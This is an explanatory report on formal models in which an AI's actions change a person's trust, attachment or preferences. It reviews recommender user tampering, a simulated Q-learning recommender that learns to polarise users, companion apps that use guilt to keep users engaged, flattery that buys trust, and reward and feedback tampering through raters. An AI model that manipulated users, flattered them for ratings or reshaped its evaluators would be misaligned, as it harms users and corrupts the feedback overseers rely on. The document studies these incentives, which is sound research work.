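# Modelling a person's trust in and attachment to an AI as state the AI can influence

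## What it means to treat trust and attachment as state

Formal models of AI incentives describe an AI system as an agent that chooses actions to maximise some quantity. They usually include a principal, the person the AI acts for, whose instructions or ratings steer it. Most of these models treat the principal's judgement as fixed. In a smaller group, from robotics, recommender systems and AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as people want), the AI's actions can change the principal, including the principal's trust in the AI and attachment to it.

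Suppose a woman has used the same assistant for eight months, at first for work and lately also to talk about her father's illness. She asks it whether to take a job in another city, gets a sensible but thin answer, and rates it five stars. She would have given the same answer three stars if it had come from a system she had never used. The two extra stars come from her eight months with the assistant, but the company that runs it just records a five.

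Treating trust and attachment as state means modelling them as variables whose values depend on what has happened so far and which the assistant's next action can raise or lower. The variables that record how a person stands towards an AI at a given time make up the relationship state. A modeller could instead attribute a person's star ratings to a trait, since some people rate generously, or to noise that averages out over many raters. An agent that maximises ratings can't influence a trait or noise, but it may be able to earn higher ratings by changing a state.

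### Trust, reliance and attachment

Following human-factors research, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, such as taking the agent's advice or handing over a task. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also distinguishes the attitude from the behaviour, and divides trust into dispositional, situational and learned trust. Learned trust is the natural candidate for a state variable because it forms through experience with the system.

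People sometimes avoid a source they trust and use one they doubt. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students about explanations of electrical-engineering problems, some from people and some from an AI. The students trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the AI but used it because it was private and always available; one called it "terrible at math" and still turned to it when stuck at two in the morning. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, but they do show that a model that infers trust from usage will mistake some people's distrust for trust, and the reverse. Counting accepted advice can also mislead because, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out, a person may accept a suggestion only because she had already reached the same answer.

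Some philosophers would object that nobody can trust an AI in the full sense. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) draws on Karen Jones's account, in which trust involves optimism about another's goodwill, and concludes that a machine without goodwill is not a proper object of such trust, though people may rely on it. This objection is about whether trust in an AI is appropriate. A model of incentives requires only that people have this attitude and act on it, so the thinner definition is enough.

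Attachment is harder to define. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists four markers from attachment theory, which began as an account of infants and their carers. People stay close to the attachment figure, suffer when separated from it, turn to it for comfort in distress (a safe haven), and feel secure enough because of it to go out and do other things (a secure base). He argues that users of companion apps show all four. Some Replika users kept the app open while they worked, and in a survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, and only a pet more.

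Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads*, use a stricter standard. Following the psychologist Mary Ainsworth, they count a tie as an affectional bond if it lasts, is specific to one figure, matters emotionally, makes the person want closeness and makes involuntary separation painful. It becomes attachment only if the person also seeks security and comfort from the figure and uses it as a base for exploring. Liking, trust and heavy use do not establish any of this. By that standard, they agree with an earlier verdict that no current human–robot relationship qualifies. Much of the disagreement with De Freitas is about evidence. He relies largely on interviews, surveys and online posts, while they want to see whether a frightened or exhausted person goes to this agent in particular when another is available.

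A workable middle definition for modelling is that attachment is an emotional bond shown by seeking closeness to the AI, turning to it for comfort and being distressed at losing it. This leaves out the secure base, the marker for which De Freitas himself finds the evidence most tentative, and reliance, which *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) counts among its measures of attachment.

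Defined this way, attachment can occur without trust or reliance. A man may say goodnight to a companion app every evening and grieve if it shuts down, but distrust what it says about drug doses and check them elsewhere. He may also trust his navigation app completely and follow it through unfamiliar streets, then replace it without regret.

### Four models and the person in them

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives its usual form as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R⟩. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected sum of rewards up to some horizon.

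Including the relationship in S can change which advice is best, as a toy example shows. Each day for ten days, an assistant gives either blunt advice, which earns a rating of 3, or agreeable advice, which is less useful and earns 2. If nothing else varies, the best policy is to give blunt advice every day, which earns 30. Suppose the relationship can also be cool or warm. It starts cool, agreeable advice makes it warm the next day, blunt advice makes it cool the next day, and a warm user adds 2 to any rating. The best policy is now to give agreeable advice for nine days and blunt advice on the last, when there are no later ratings for warmth to raise. This earns 2 on the first day, 4 on each of the next eight and 5 on the last, for a total of 39. Without the bonus for warmth, the same advice would earn 21.

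In that example the assistant can see whether the user is warm. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops this assumption. It adds a set of observations, a rule for how likely each observation is in each state, and an initial belief, which the agent updates with each observation. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) treats a person's trust in a delivery robot as a hidden state that is either low or high. The robot sees only whether she lets it make the delivery or does the job by hand. Her choice also depends on how complex the delivery is, so a single refusal is weak evidence of low trust. Suppose a trusting person hands over a complex delivery 60% of the time and a distrustful one 20% of the time. If the robot starts with even odds and she hands over a complex delivery, it should raise its belief in high trust to 75%.

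Causal influence diagrams (CIDs) don't use numbers. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a CID as a directed graph without cycles and with three types of node: decision nodes, which the agent sets; utility nodes, which the agent tries to maximise; and chance nodes (called "structure nodes" in the paper) for everything else. Arrows show what affects what. In the paper's example, a recommender chooses posts, the posts affect the user's opinions, and posts and opinions together affect clicks, which are the utility. Because opinion lies on a path from the decision to the utility, the system may have an incentive to change it, which Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. A graph without the opinion node is simpler but can't be used to check for this incentive.

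The assistance game gives the human a more active part. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this game between a human and a robot that receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows, and the robot has to infer θ from what she does. In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

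Suppose θ = 0.52, meaning she slightly prefers paperclips. Acting alone, she would make two paperclips. If the robot starts with no idea of θ and assumes she chose as if she were working alone, it will infer a strong preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each item, and the robot understands that she is nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. In this game she therefore does better by teaching the robot θ, which is assumed to be settled throughout.

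That presumption has loosened only a little. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes an objective that the human knows and the robot does not. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets preferences change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot affect it. The paper also proves why this restriction is needed. If an adversary can choose each preference in response to earlier play, there are games with three possible preferences and two human actions in which any learning method scores, on average, at least a sixth of a point per round less than the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, where a perfect round scores one point. The paper's guarantees do not cover a user whose preferences change as she grows fond of her assistant, but she is not an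 adversary, so the theorem does not show that learning must fail in her case.

Reward models are the version most relevant to chatbots. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and a learned function r is fitted to their choices and then used as the target for training the chatbot. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

p(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

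Here x is the prompt and y and y′ are the answers. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, comparisons reveal only differences between scores. If the woman with the five stars adds two points to everything her assistant writes, the points cancel whenever she compares two of its answers, so they don't distort the reward model. Her attachment distorts the model only if it makes her favour one kind of answer over another.

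In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) let the score depend on the rater's state s, so that r(x, y) becomes r(x, y | s). Suppose strangers score a warm answer half a point below a blunt one, and attached users score it half a point above. Strangers then choose the warm answer 38% of the time and attached users 62%. In data drawn equally from both groups, the warm answer is chosen 50% of the time, so the reward model learns that the two answers are equally good, which neither group believes. Collecting more data does not help if the shift is persistent and runs in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are writing about strained, tired annotators, and they offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. They have no measurements of attachment, but their formula could include it as part of s.

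As usually used, all four models assume that the person's preferences are fixed, or at least do not change in response to the AI, and that her judgement of an answer does not depend on her history with whoever gave it. These assumptions come more from convention than from the mathematics, since one can add trust to the state space, draw a node for attachment, or condition the score on the rater. However, Carroll and colleagues warn that enlarging the state does not settle which version of a changed person should do the evaluating.

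### Three routes: behaviour, ratings and welfare

In a model that treats a person's trust and attachment as state, that state can affect what she does, how she rates the AI, or how well her life goes.

Guo and colleagues model the behavioural route. A robot scans a site for threats and recommends whether its human partner should put on heavy protective gear. The more the partner trusts the robot, the more likely they are to follow the recommendation. The basic version of this model does not reward trust itself. Trust matters because it affects whether the partner wears the gear, and an unprotected person who meets a threat gets hurt.

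A person's trust in and attachment to an AI also change the ratings they give it, such as the number of stars, even if the AI's work and the person's other decisions stay the same.

A relationship with an AI can directly affect a person's welfare, for better or worse. De Freitas cites experiments in which talking to a companion app temporarily relieved loneliness, while *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) cites research documenting anxiety, guilt and continued use despite distress among companion users. Welfare affects an AI's policy only if the designer includes it in the objective or the ratings happen to reflect it.

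A modeller must state which routes are present because the same numbers can support opposite conclusions about whether the user benefits. In the ten-day example, warmth added 2 to each rating. If that bonus reflects a real benefit, such as enjoying friendly company, the agreeable policy leaves the user 9 points better off than blunt advice would (39 against 30). If the bonus exists only in the ratings, she is 9 points worse off (21 against 30). The transition probabilities, rewards and optimal policy are the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to determine which interpretation of the reward is correct.

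The routes can also conflict. De Freitas describes an audit of five companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, such as guilt appeals about neglecting the companion. These tactics increased engagement, so they would count as success in a model with only the behavioural route and a reward for time spent. One route can also affect another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a policy optimised against a reward model can change the distribution of later comparisons. If the policy also changes the raters, the next reward model is trained on judgements from people the previous one helped to shape.

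### Five questions for any such model

Models of this kind use different notations and serve different purposes. Five questions make them comparable.

1. What is the state? It may be trust, attachment, opinion or a whole reward function, and the AI may observe it or have to infer it.
2. What moves it? In many robot models trust follows performance. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that language-based agents can produce warmth and apparent empathy independently of competence, so a model in which only good work builds trust would miss a cheaper way to build it.
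3. Which routes does it take: behaviour, ratings, welfare or some combination?
4. What does the best policy then do? It may earn trust, flatter, leave the person alone or exploit her, and the answer can change with the horizon, as it did on the tenth day of the example.
5. What does the model leave out? In *Do You Trust the Process?* (2025), a model of trust in institutions, trust is a single number. The paper describes this as standard practice and defends it as adequate to its purpose, while conceding that a formal definition may miss part of what the word means. Khan and Blagrove object to the single number for relationships in particular. Attachment and the looser kind of bond are on their account different systems, which do different things for a person, and a scale from weak to strong cannot tell them apart.

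## User tampering in recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which posts, articles or videos to show each user of a platform. Some designers treat recommendation as a sequence of choices and train the system by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from the resulting rewards. An agent trained this way can learn that today's recommendation affects tomorrow's clicks, and the recommendation may do so partly by changing the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) analysed this possibility in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They say a recommender engages in user tampering when it manipulates a user's opinions through what it shows her as part of a policy for maximising long-term engagement.

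The user in the model has political opinions but no attitude towards the platform. Trust can replace opinion in the same diagram, and most of the analysis still applies.

### Adding the user to the diagram

Kasirzadeh and Evans start from the kind of Markov decision process that recommender designers commonly use. The state is a record of what the system has shown and what the user clicked. The action is choosing the next item to show, and the reward measures engagement, for example with one point per click.

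The causal influence diagram for this setup is a simple chain. At step 1, the agent sees the click record, S₁, and chooses a recommendation, A₁. Together, S₁ and A₁ determine the next record, S₂. Comparing S₁ with S₂ shows whether the user clicked, which determines the reward, R₁. Every path from a recommendation to a reward runs through the click record. Designers intend this path, because it rewards the agent for showing people things they click on.

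Kasirzadeh and Evans then show that the chain leaves out why a user clicks. Alice and Bob are students who have just joined a platform, and both have clicked on the same three articles it showed them about student politics. Alice clicked because politics interests her, and Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their click records are identical, so the chain gives them the same chance of clicking on the next article, which is about federal politics, but Alice is more likely to click.

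The diagram therefore needs a variable, H, for the user's interests that the record does not capture (Kasirzadeh and Evans use θᵀ, where T stands for the transition function). Adding H requires two new kinds of arrow. One runs from the user's interests to the next record, because interests affect clicks. The other runs from each recommendation to the user's later interests, because what people read can change what they care about. Kasirzadeh and Evans claim only that this second influence may exist and don't specify its strength or direction.

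The new arrows create a path that designers did not intend:

A₁ → H₂ → S₃ → R₂

The recommendation at step 1 changes the user's interests at step 2, which affect whether she clicks on the next item and therefore the reward for showing it, R₂. This gives an agent an incentive to influence her interests only if its objective includes R₂. A system that maximises only the next click has no such incentive, although it may still change her interests by accident.

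### Testing the diagram for an incentive

Everitt and colleagues precisely defined instrumental control incentives in *Agent Incentives*. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its expected utility would change when X took the value it would have had under a different decision, while the agent's actual decision stayed fixed. This must be true for every policy that maximises the agent's expected utility.

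In a made-up example, a recommender shows a user one post today and one tomorrow. Today's post can be calm, with a 40% chance of a click, or angry, with a 30% chance. After a calm post, she has a 40% chance of clicking tomorrow, but an angry post agitates her and raises that chance to 70%. The angry post is the better choice for the recommender because it gets 1.0 expected clicks over the two days, against 0.8 for the calm one. If she saw the angry post but her mood were what it would have been after the calm one, expected clicks would fall to 0.7, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on her mood.

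Designers seldom have the numbers this calculation needs, but Everitt and colleagues proved that the diagram alone is enough to determine whether such an incentive is possible. A diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node.

The requirement that the path start at the decision corrected an earlier approach. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) asked whether an agent would gain from setting a variable by any means. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that this overstates an agent's incentives. Under that test, a chess program would have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so. For a recommender, the corrected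 test excludes the opinions a user held before she joined the platform and includes those she holds after using it.

Everitt and colleagues proved the theorem for a single decision, but a recommender makes many. One can still apply the theorem by treating the choice of a whole policy as the single decision, and they say the one-decision setting is adequate for this use. Modelling the choice this way keeps the path through the user's interests.

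The test is more informative when it finds no path, because then the incentive cannot exist. If there is a path, the incentive may or may not exist, depending on the numbers, and the diagram doesn't show how strong it is. The test also ignores side effects. A recommender could make its users angrier without having any incentive to, if their anger didn't affect its reward.

### Learnable tampering and exploited tampering

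Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore define user tampering twice, once as a possibility and once as something a trained system does.

User tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden interests at some step. A causal path through those interests is not enough for such a goal, because the system must also be able to change them in a way that raises its expected reward.

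A recommender *exploits* user tampering if its learned policy differs in at least one state from the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on the user's later interests. This definition compares two training runs, so in principle one can check it without determining what the system intends.

A difference in a single state is also enough to meet the definition, even if it comes from an arbitrary choice between two equally good items. The definition doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. A music service that plays accessible jazz first, because listeners who start there come to enjoy harder jazz later, would count as exploiting user tampering.

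### Why fixes for reward tampering mostly fail

Researchers had already proposed several remedies for a problem that looks similar, in which an agent can alter its own reward function. In an example from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), an agent moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent visits a user, who corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that change the reward for each object. An ordinary reward-maximising agent uses the tiles to make both objects rewarding, then collects both.

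Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that user tampering is different from reward tampering. The recommender's reward function never changes, so a click is always worth one point. The agent instead changes the user, who is part of the environment whose behaviour the transition function describes. They call this transition tampering.

The difference matters because most remedies protect the reward function. One remedy has the agent judge all future events by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by giving itself a more generous one later. In the grid, this removes the agent's incentive to step on the tiles. In the recommender, it doesn't help, because the current reward function gives one point per click and a user whom the agent has polarised clicks more.

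Everitt and colleagues describe four kinds of agent that avoid tampering with their reward function. Three of them depend on an assumption called uninformativeness, which means that the hidden parameters of the reward function have no influence on what happens next in the environment. These are:

- an agent that judges the future by its current reward function and foresees that a different function would change its later actions, so that its only reason to influence the function is to preserve it;
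- an agent that treats the user's true preferences as fixed but unknown and learns about them from what she does;
- an agent that maximises the reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy.

Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a recommender cannot satisfy this assumption. If the state records past clicks, the user's hidden interests influence the state. If it omits them, the algorithm cannot connect its recommendations with their results, so it cannot learn.

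The fourth agent plans as if it will always act on its current reward function, and it does not need uninformativeness. A recommender can apply this idea by using an explicit model of the user's preferences and being rewarded for the clicks the model predicts, whatever the user actually does. Everitt and colleagues proposed this in *Agent Incentives*, on the condition that the model predicts what the user would have clicked on before earlier posts affected her, so that the system gains no reward by changing the real user. Path-specific objectives, discussed later with the penalties, develop the same idea of removing one path from what the agent maximises.

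Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that this could work in theory but doubt that anyone yet knows how to do it well. Suppose a user becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the platform. A system that relies on the old model will keep showing her very little politics despite her new interest. To update the model safely, the designer must separate changes that the system caused from changes that would have happened anyway.

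The boundary between the two kinds of tampering is less firm than this suggests. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues had already mentioned social media as a possible case of reward tampering, hypothesising that algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. They also concede that nobody can identify reward-function tampering from an ordinary Markov decision process, because someone must first decide which part of the world counts as the reward function. Kasirzadeh and Evans are right if it is the rule that turns clicks into points, but if it is the user's own judgement, and clicks are only evidence of that judgement, then changing the user is reward tampering. The narrower reading is natural for a recommender rewarded for clicks, but less so for an assistant rewarded for ratings.

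### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans also trained a recommender to see whether it would exploit a user it could change. In each episode, it makes 30 recommendations to one simulated user and earns one point per click. Each recommendation comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users start with different probabilities of clicking on each source.

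| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The simulation has one rule for how users change. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies her probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1. It does the same to a right-wing user's probability of clicking on right-wing posts when she sees a left-wing post. The centrist does not change. Click probabilities are capped at 0.75 to keep users from becoming implausibly extreme.

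A rough calculation shows how polarising a user can earn a recommender more clicks. Suppose, for illustration, that the factor is always 1.1. Thirty left-wing posts shown to the strong-left user earn 12 clicks on average. If the recommender shows seven right-wing posts first, they earn only 0.7 clicks, but they raise her chance of clicking a left-wing post to the 0.75 limit. The remaining 23 left-wing posts then earn 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18. With a factor of 1.01, the causal diagram is the same, but this plan earns fewer than 11 clicks, so the recommender does better to show only left-wing posts.

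The agent's only input is how many posts from each source it has shown and how many of them the user clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it by Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how much reward will follow each action in each state. They chose basic Q-learning over the deep neural-network version common in industry because, they say, the basic version provably approaches the optimal policy. That guarantee normally assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, but a click record leaves some of this out, as the story of Alice and Bob shows. Repeated training runs still converged on much the same policy.

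The trained recommender then ran for 10,000 episodes with each user. For roughly the first quarter of an episode, it showed left-wing users mostly left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed what kind of users they were. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, although they seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed them mainly left-wing posts, which they were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed the centrist user what he already liked. The same pattern appeared with four users who were not in the training data, including an "extremely left" user with a 50% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 5% chance for the other sources.

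The pattern is good evidence of exploitation, since a recommender that could not change its users would gain little by spending a quarter of the episode on posts they ignore. The evidence is still indirect, because the definition requires a comparison with an agent trained in a world where users do not change. Kasirzadeh and Evans instead compared their recommender with a random one and with a simple rule that picks sources at random for the first third of the episode, then stays with the one that has the best click rate.

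This simple rule earned about as much reward as the trained agent. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the agent learned to manipulate when less manipulative policies with similar rewards existed. The result could also mean that a platform can avoid manipulation without losing much reward. The comparison doesn't show which reading is right, because the simple rule also polarises partisan users. It picks at random for ten posts, so a partisan user sees about three from the opposing side, which polarises her.

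The simulation is an early demonstration, on toy users, that a standard algorithm can find and use a way of changing people when its designers have built one into the environment. It does not establish whether real users can be changed in this way. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their rule on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, but they describe the rule as greatly simplified.

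### Later tests

Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), built on the 2021 preprint of Kasirzadeh and Evans's paper. Sparr trained recommender systems with deep Q-learning and tested each one on 1,000 simulated users. Each user's political belief is a number between −1 and 1, which moves towards content close to it and away from distant content. Users who rarely see anything they want to click may leave the platform.

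Sparr's ordinary agent, which earned a point for any click, shifted beliefs only a little on average. It gathered users around two moderate positions, one on each side, and left fewer people at the extremes. This differs from Kasirzadeh and Evans's result, probably because the two environments produce clicks differently. Polarised users click more in the earlier simulation. In Sparr's, the chance of a click depends on how well a post matches the user's belief, and the system has content for every belief, so an extreme user clicks no more than a moderate one. Recommendations can affect reward by changing beliefs in both environments, but Sparr's agent had little to gain from changing them.

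When Sparr rewarded an agent only for clicks on far-left or far-right content, the agent drove most users to one extreme or the other. Its users clicked on 59% of recommendations, compared with 60% for the ordinary agent, and 18% of them left the platform, compared with 15%. Centrist users were the hardest to move, and close to half of them left. Because the reward was designed to encourage manipulation, the result shows that such a system is feasible in simulation but is little evidence of whether one would arise by accident.

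Sparr gave each user an engagement score that starts at zero, rises as she clicks and multiplies the effect of content on her beliefs. The score represents the idea that a new user may not yet trust the platform enough for it to influence her. With users who leaned slightly left or right, the agent first showed posts they already agreed with, which raised their scores, and only then moved to extreme content. It learned to raise the scores, though it received no direct reward for doing so, because engaged users' beliefs were easier to change.

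*SimUSER* (2025) tested a different part of the causal path, the effect of what a system shows users on their ratings. Its users were language models prompted to behave like film viewers. A recommender showed 50 of them only action and horror films, and the researchers asked them to rate 500 randomly chosen films after they had scrolled through 5, 20 and 50 pages. Ratings for the over-represented genres tended to rise, especially after 20 pages, while ratings for very different genres generally fell. The recommender followed a fixed rule, so this is not evidence that a system would learn to exploit the effect, and the researchers say the result needs checking on other data. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studies the question in chatbots, which a later section covers.

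### Replacing opinion with trust

Suppose Chloe and Dan have each accepted an assistant's last three suggestions. Chloe accepted them because she trusts the assistant, while Dan had already reached the same answers. If the assistant now advises both of them to move their pensions, Chloe is more likely to do it, although no one could predict that difference from the logs.

As with Alice and Bob, the diagram needs a hidden variable, here the user's trust. The assistant's advice changes her trust, her trust affects whether she follows the next piece of advice, and her actions affect the reward. This path has the same form as before, so the assistant may have an instrumental control incentive on her trust, though the test does not distinguish between earning that trust and manipulating her into it.

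Exploitation may be harder to notice in an assistant than in a recommender. In the polarisation experiment, the recommender's strategy was visible because it got fewer clicks than it could have for a quarter of the episode. An assistant that builds trust by flattery may show no such loss, because users may rate the flattery well on the day they receive it.

Trust can also affect how the user scores the assistant's work. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider a similar case in an appendix, where the designer rewards the system for behaviour that the state does not record, such as time spent on an article. They add another hidden variable, θᴿ, that affects this behaviour and that the system's recommendations can change. They separate θᴿ from the user's interests for clarity but expect the two to be correlated. The connection is closer with trust, since one attitude may affect both whether the user follows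 the assistant's advice and how many stars she gives it.

The user is then both part of the environment, because the assistant's results depend on what she does, and the evaluator, because its reward depends on how she judges those results. The designer collects ratings to use her judgement as the reward function, so an assistant that makes her more lenient changes what the designer relies on. Changing her trust could still be classed as only transition tampering if the number of stars is treated as an observation and the rule that converts stars into reward as fixed. If the ratings also train a reward model, changing her trust is close to what Everitt and colleagues call feedback tampering, in which an agent influences the human feedback that shapes its reward function.

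Under this reading, the remedies for reward tampering become relevant again, but they are not enough. The one that held some promise for recommenders was an agent that ignores future changes in its reward function. This agent needs the reward function to be private, meaning that the function's parameters do not directly affect the environment. Trust violates this condition because a user who trusts the recommender more gives higher star ratings and is also more likely to act on its advice.

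In an example with invented numbers, flattering a wary user today loses the assistant one point, because the answer is less useful, but makes her trusting tomorrow. Tomorrow the assistant receives her rating as points if she follows its advice and zero if she does not. A wary user follows advice half the time and rates it 3, for an average of 1.5 points. A trusting user follows it nine times in ten and rates it 4, for an average of 3.6. The assistant therefore has an incentive to flatter her, since it loses one point today and gains an average of 2.1 tomorrow.

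Suppose the designer makes the assistant score tomorrow's advice by today's rating standard, so that advice she follows always counts as 3 points. The trusting user is then worth 2.7 points. Flattery still gains 1.2 points, more than it loses, because she still follows more advice. To remove the incentive completely, the designer would also have to make the assistant plan as if her trust had no effect on what she does. The assistant would then misjudge its own influence. It would expect a user who now follows nearly all its advice to be as cautious as she was at first, and might take too little care over advice that she will act on without checking.

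The agent that learns the user's fixed preferences from her behaviour has a different problem with trust. It needs a rule for how likely each rating is, given her true preferences. As Everitt and colleagues explain, the agent cannot learn this rule from data within the model because it never observes those preferences, so the designer has to supply it. If the rule includes the effect of trust, the agent can give less weight to a five-star rating from a devoted user. Otherwise, it will treat her growing leniency as evidence that its advice is getting better.

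## Reward functions that change with the user

Carroll and colleagues do not assume that a user's preferences are fixed. In their opening example, a woman with health problems asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. A designer who has given the assistant one fixed reward function has already decided which request it should follow, probably without meaning to.

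### A reward function for each state of mind

Carroll and colleagues propose the Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R⟩. S is still the set of states of the world and A the set of actions. Θ is the set of what they call cognitive states, and the person is in one of these, θ, at each step. Each θ has its own reward function, R(s, a, s′; θ), so the same event can be worth 10 to her in one cognitive state and −100 in another. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. The AI's actions can therefore change θ, which was hidden but fixed in the assistance game.

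Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows all the reward functions and exactly how the AI changes which one the person has. No real designer knows this, but the assumption is meant to show that choosing which reward function to maximise is difficult even with perfect knowledge.

A cognitive state includes anything about a person that affects how she evaluates what the AI does, including her beliefs, emotions and preferences. The definition is this broad because of how designers measure reward in practice. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function in state θ as whatever the best available learning technique would return if applied to her in that state. Current techniques cannot separate settled preferences from cravings, mistaken beliefs and a liking for flattery, so the result includes them all. Carroll and colleagues doubt that being full after breakfast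 or learning a new fact should count as a change in someone's reward function, but they expect that designers will often have to lump such things together.

A bond therefore fits into θ if it changes how a user rates the assistant's replies or how much she values them. Trust that only makes her more likely to follow advice belongs in S, because it affects what happens next but not how she evaluates the replies. One attitude can do both. Since T covers both the world and the person, a modeller can let a single reply change both θ and S.

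Adding θ to S would not settle which version of the person evaluates. Once a designer has chosen a version, the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP, as Carroll and colleagues prove by putting the whole history into the state.

### Normative ambiguity

In the paper's main example, a system can show a man conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary self. Each row of the table gives one of his two reward functions.

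| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| His ordinary self | 10 | −100 |
| Himself as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Each reward function covers every step, including those when the user is in the other state. In his ordinary state, he wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them. Once he is a believer, he wants the system always to show them to him, even if he stopped believing.

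Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. The example is ambiguous because the best policy under the first row's reward function is always to do nothing, while under the second row's it is always to show the theories.

Most people would side with the man's ordinary self. Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers in a different example, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman on her couch to exercise. While she is tired, she assigns a nudge a reward of −100. Once she has exercised, she assigns nudges a reward of 100 and wants the app to nudge her even when she is tired and won't appreciate it. It is much less obvious that her tired self should take priority. Since the two cases have the same states, actions, transitions and rewards, a rule based only on the mathematics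 can't favour both the sceptical man and the energetic woman. A modeller could add whatever distinguishes the cases, but Carroll and colleagues expect much of it to be hard to elicit from people as rewards.

A bond with an AI can resemble either story. A patient may grow fond of a physiotherapy app that gets her through painful exercises, and another user may grow fond of a companion that keeps her up until three in the morning. Both may later be glad they formed the bond.

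### Whose evaluation counts

Choosing an objective for a DR-MDP means choosing which of the person's cognitive states to use when scoring each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Two of them, natural shifts and constrained real-time reward, depend on how the person would have changed without the AI, and a later section covers them along with penalties. The other six are easier to judge by their effects on the people in the examples.

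Under **real-time reward**, the person scores each step as she is at that step. The agent maximises the expected value of

Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ).

Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to this, because each click depends on the user's state when she clicks. So would a chatbot that collected a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every reply and learned to maximise the total over a conversation. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes training a chatbot to earn users' thumbs-up. That experiment is discussed later, with the other evidence on chatbots.

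In the conspiracy example, showing the man conspiracy theories gives a reward of −100 at the first step and 100 at every later step. Over two steps the total is 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing. The total is 100 over three steps and 800 over ten, compared with 30 and 100 for doing nothing, so the best policy for any horizon longer than two steps is to convert him.

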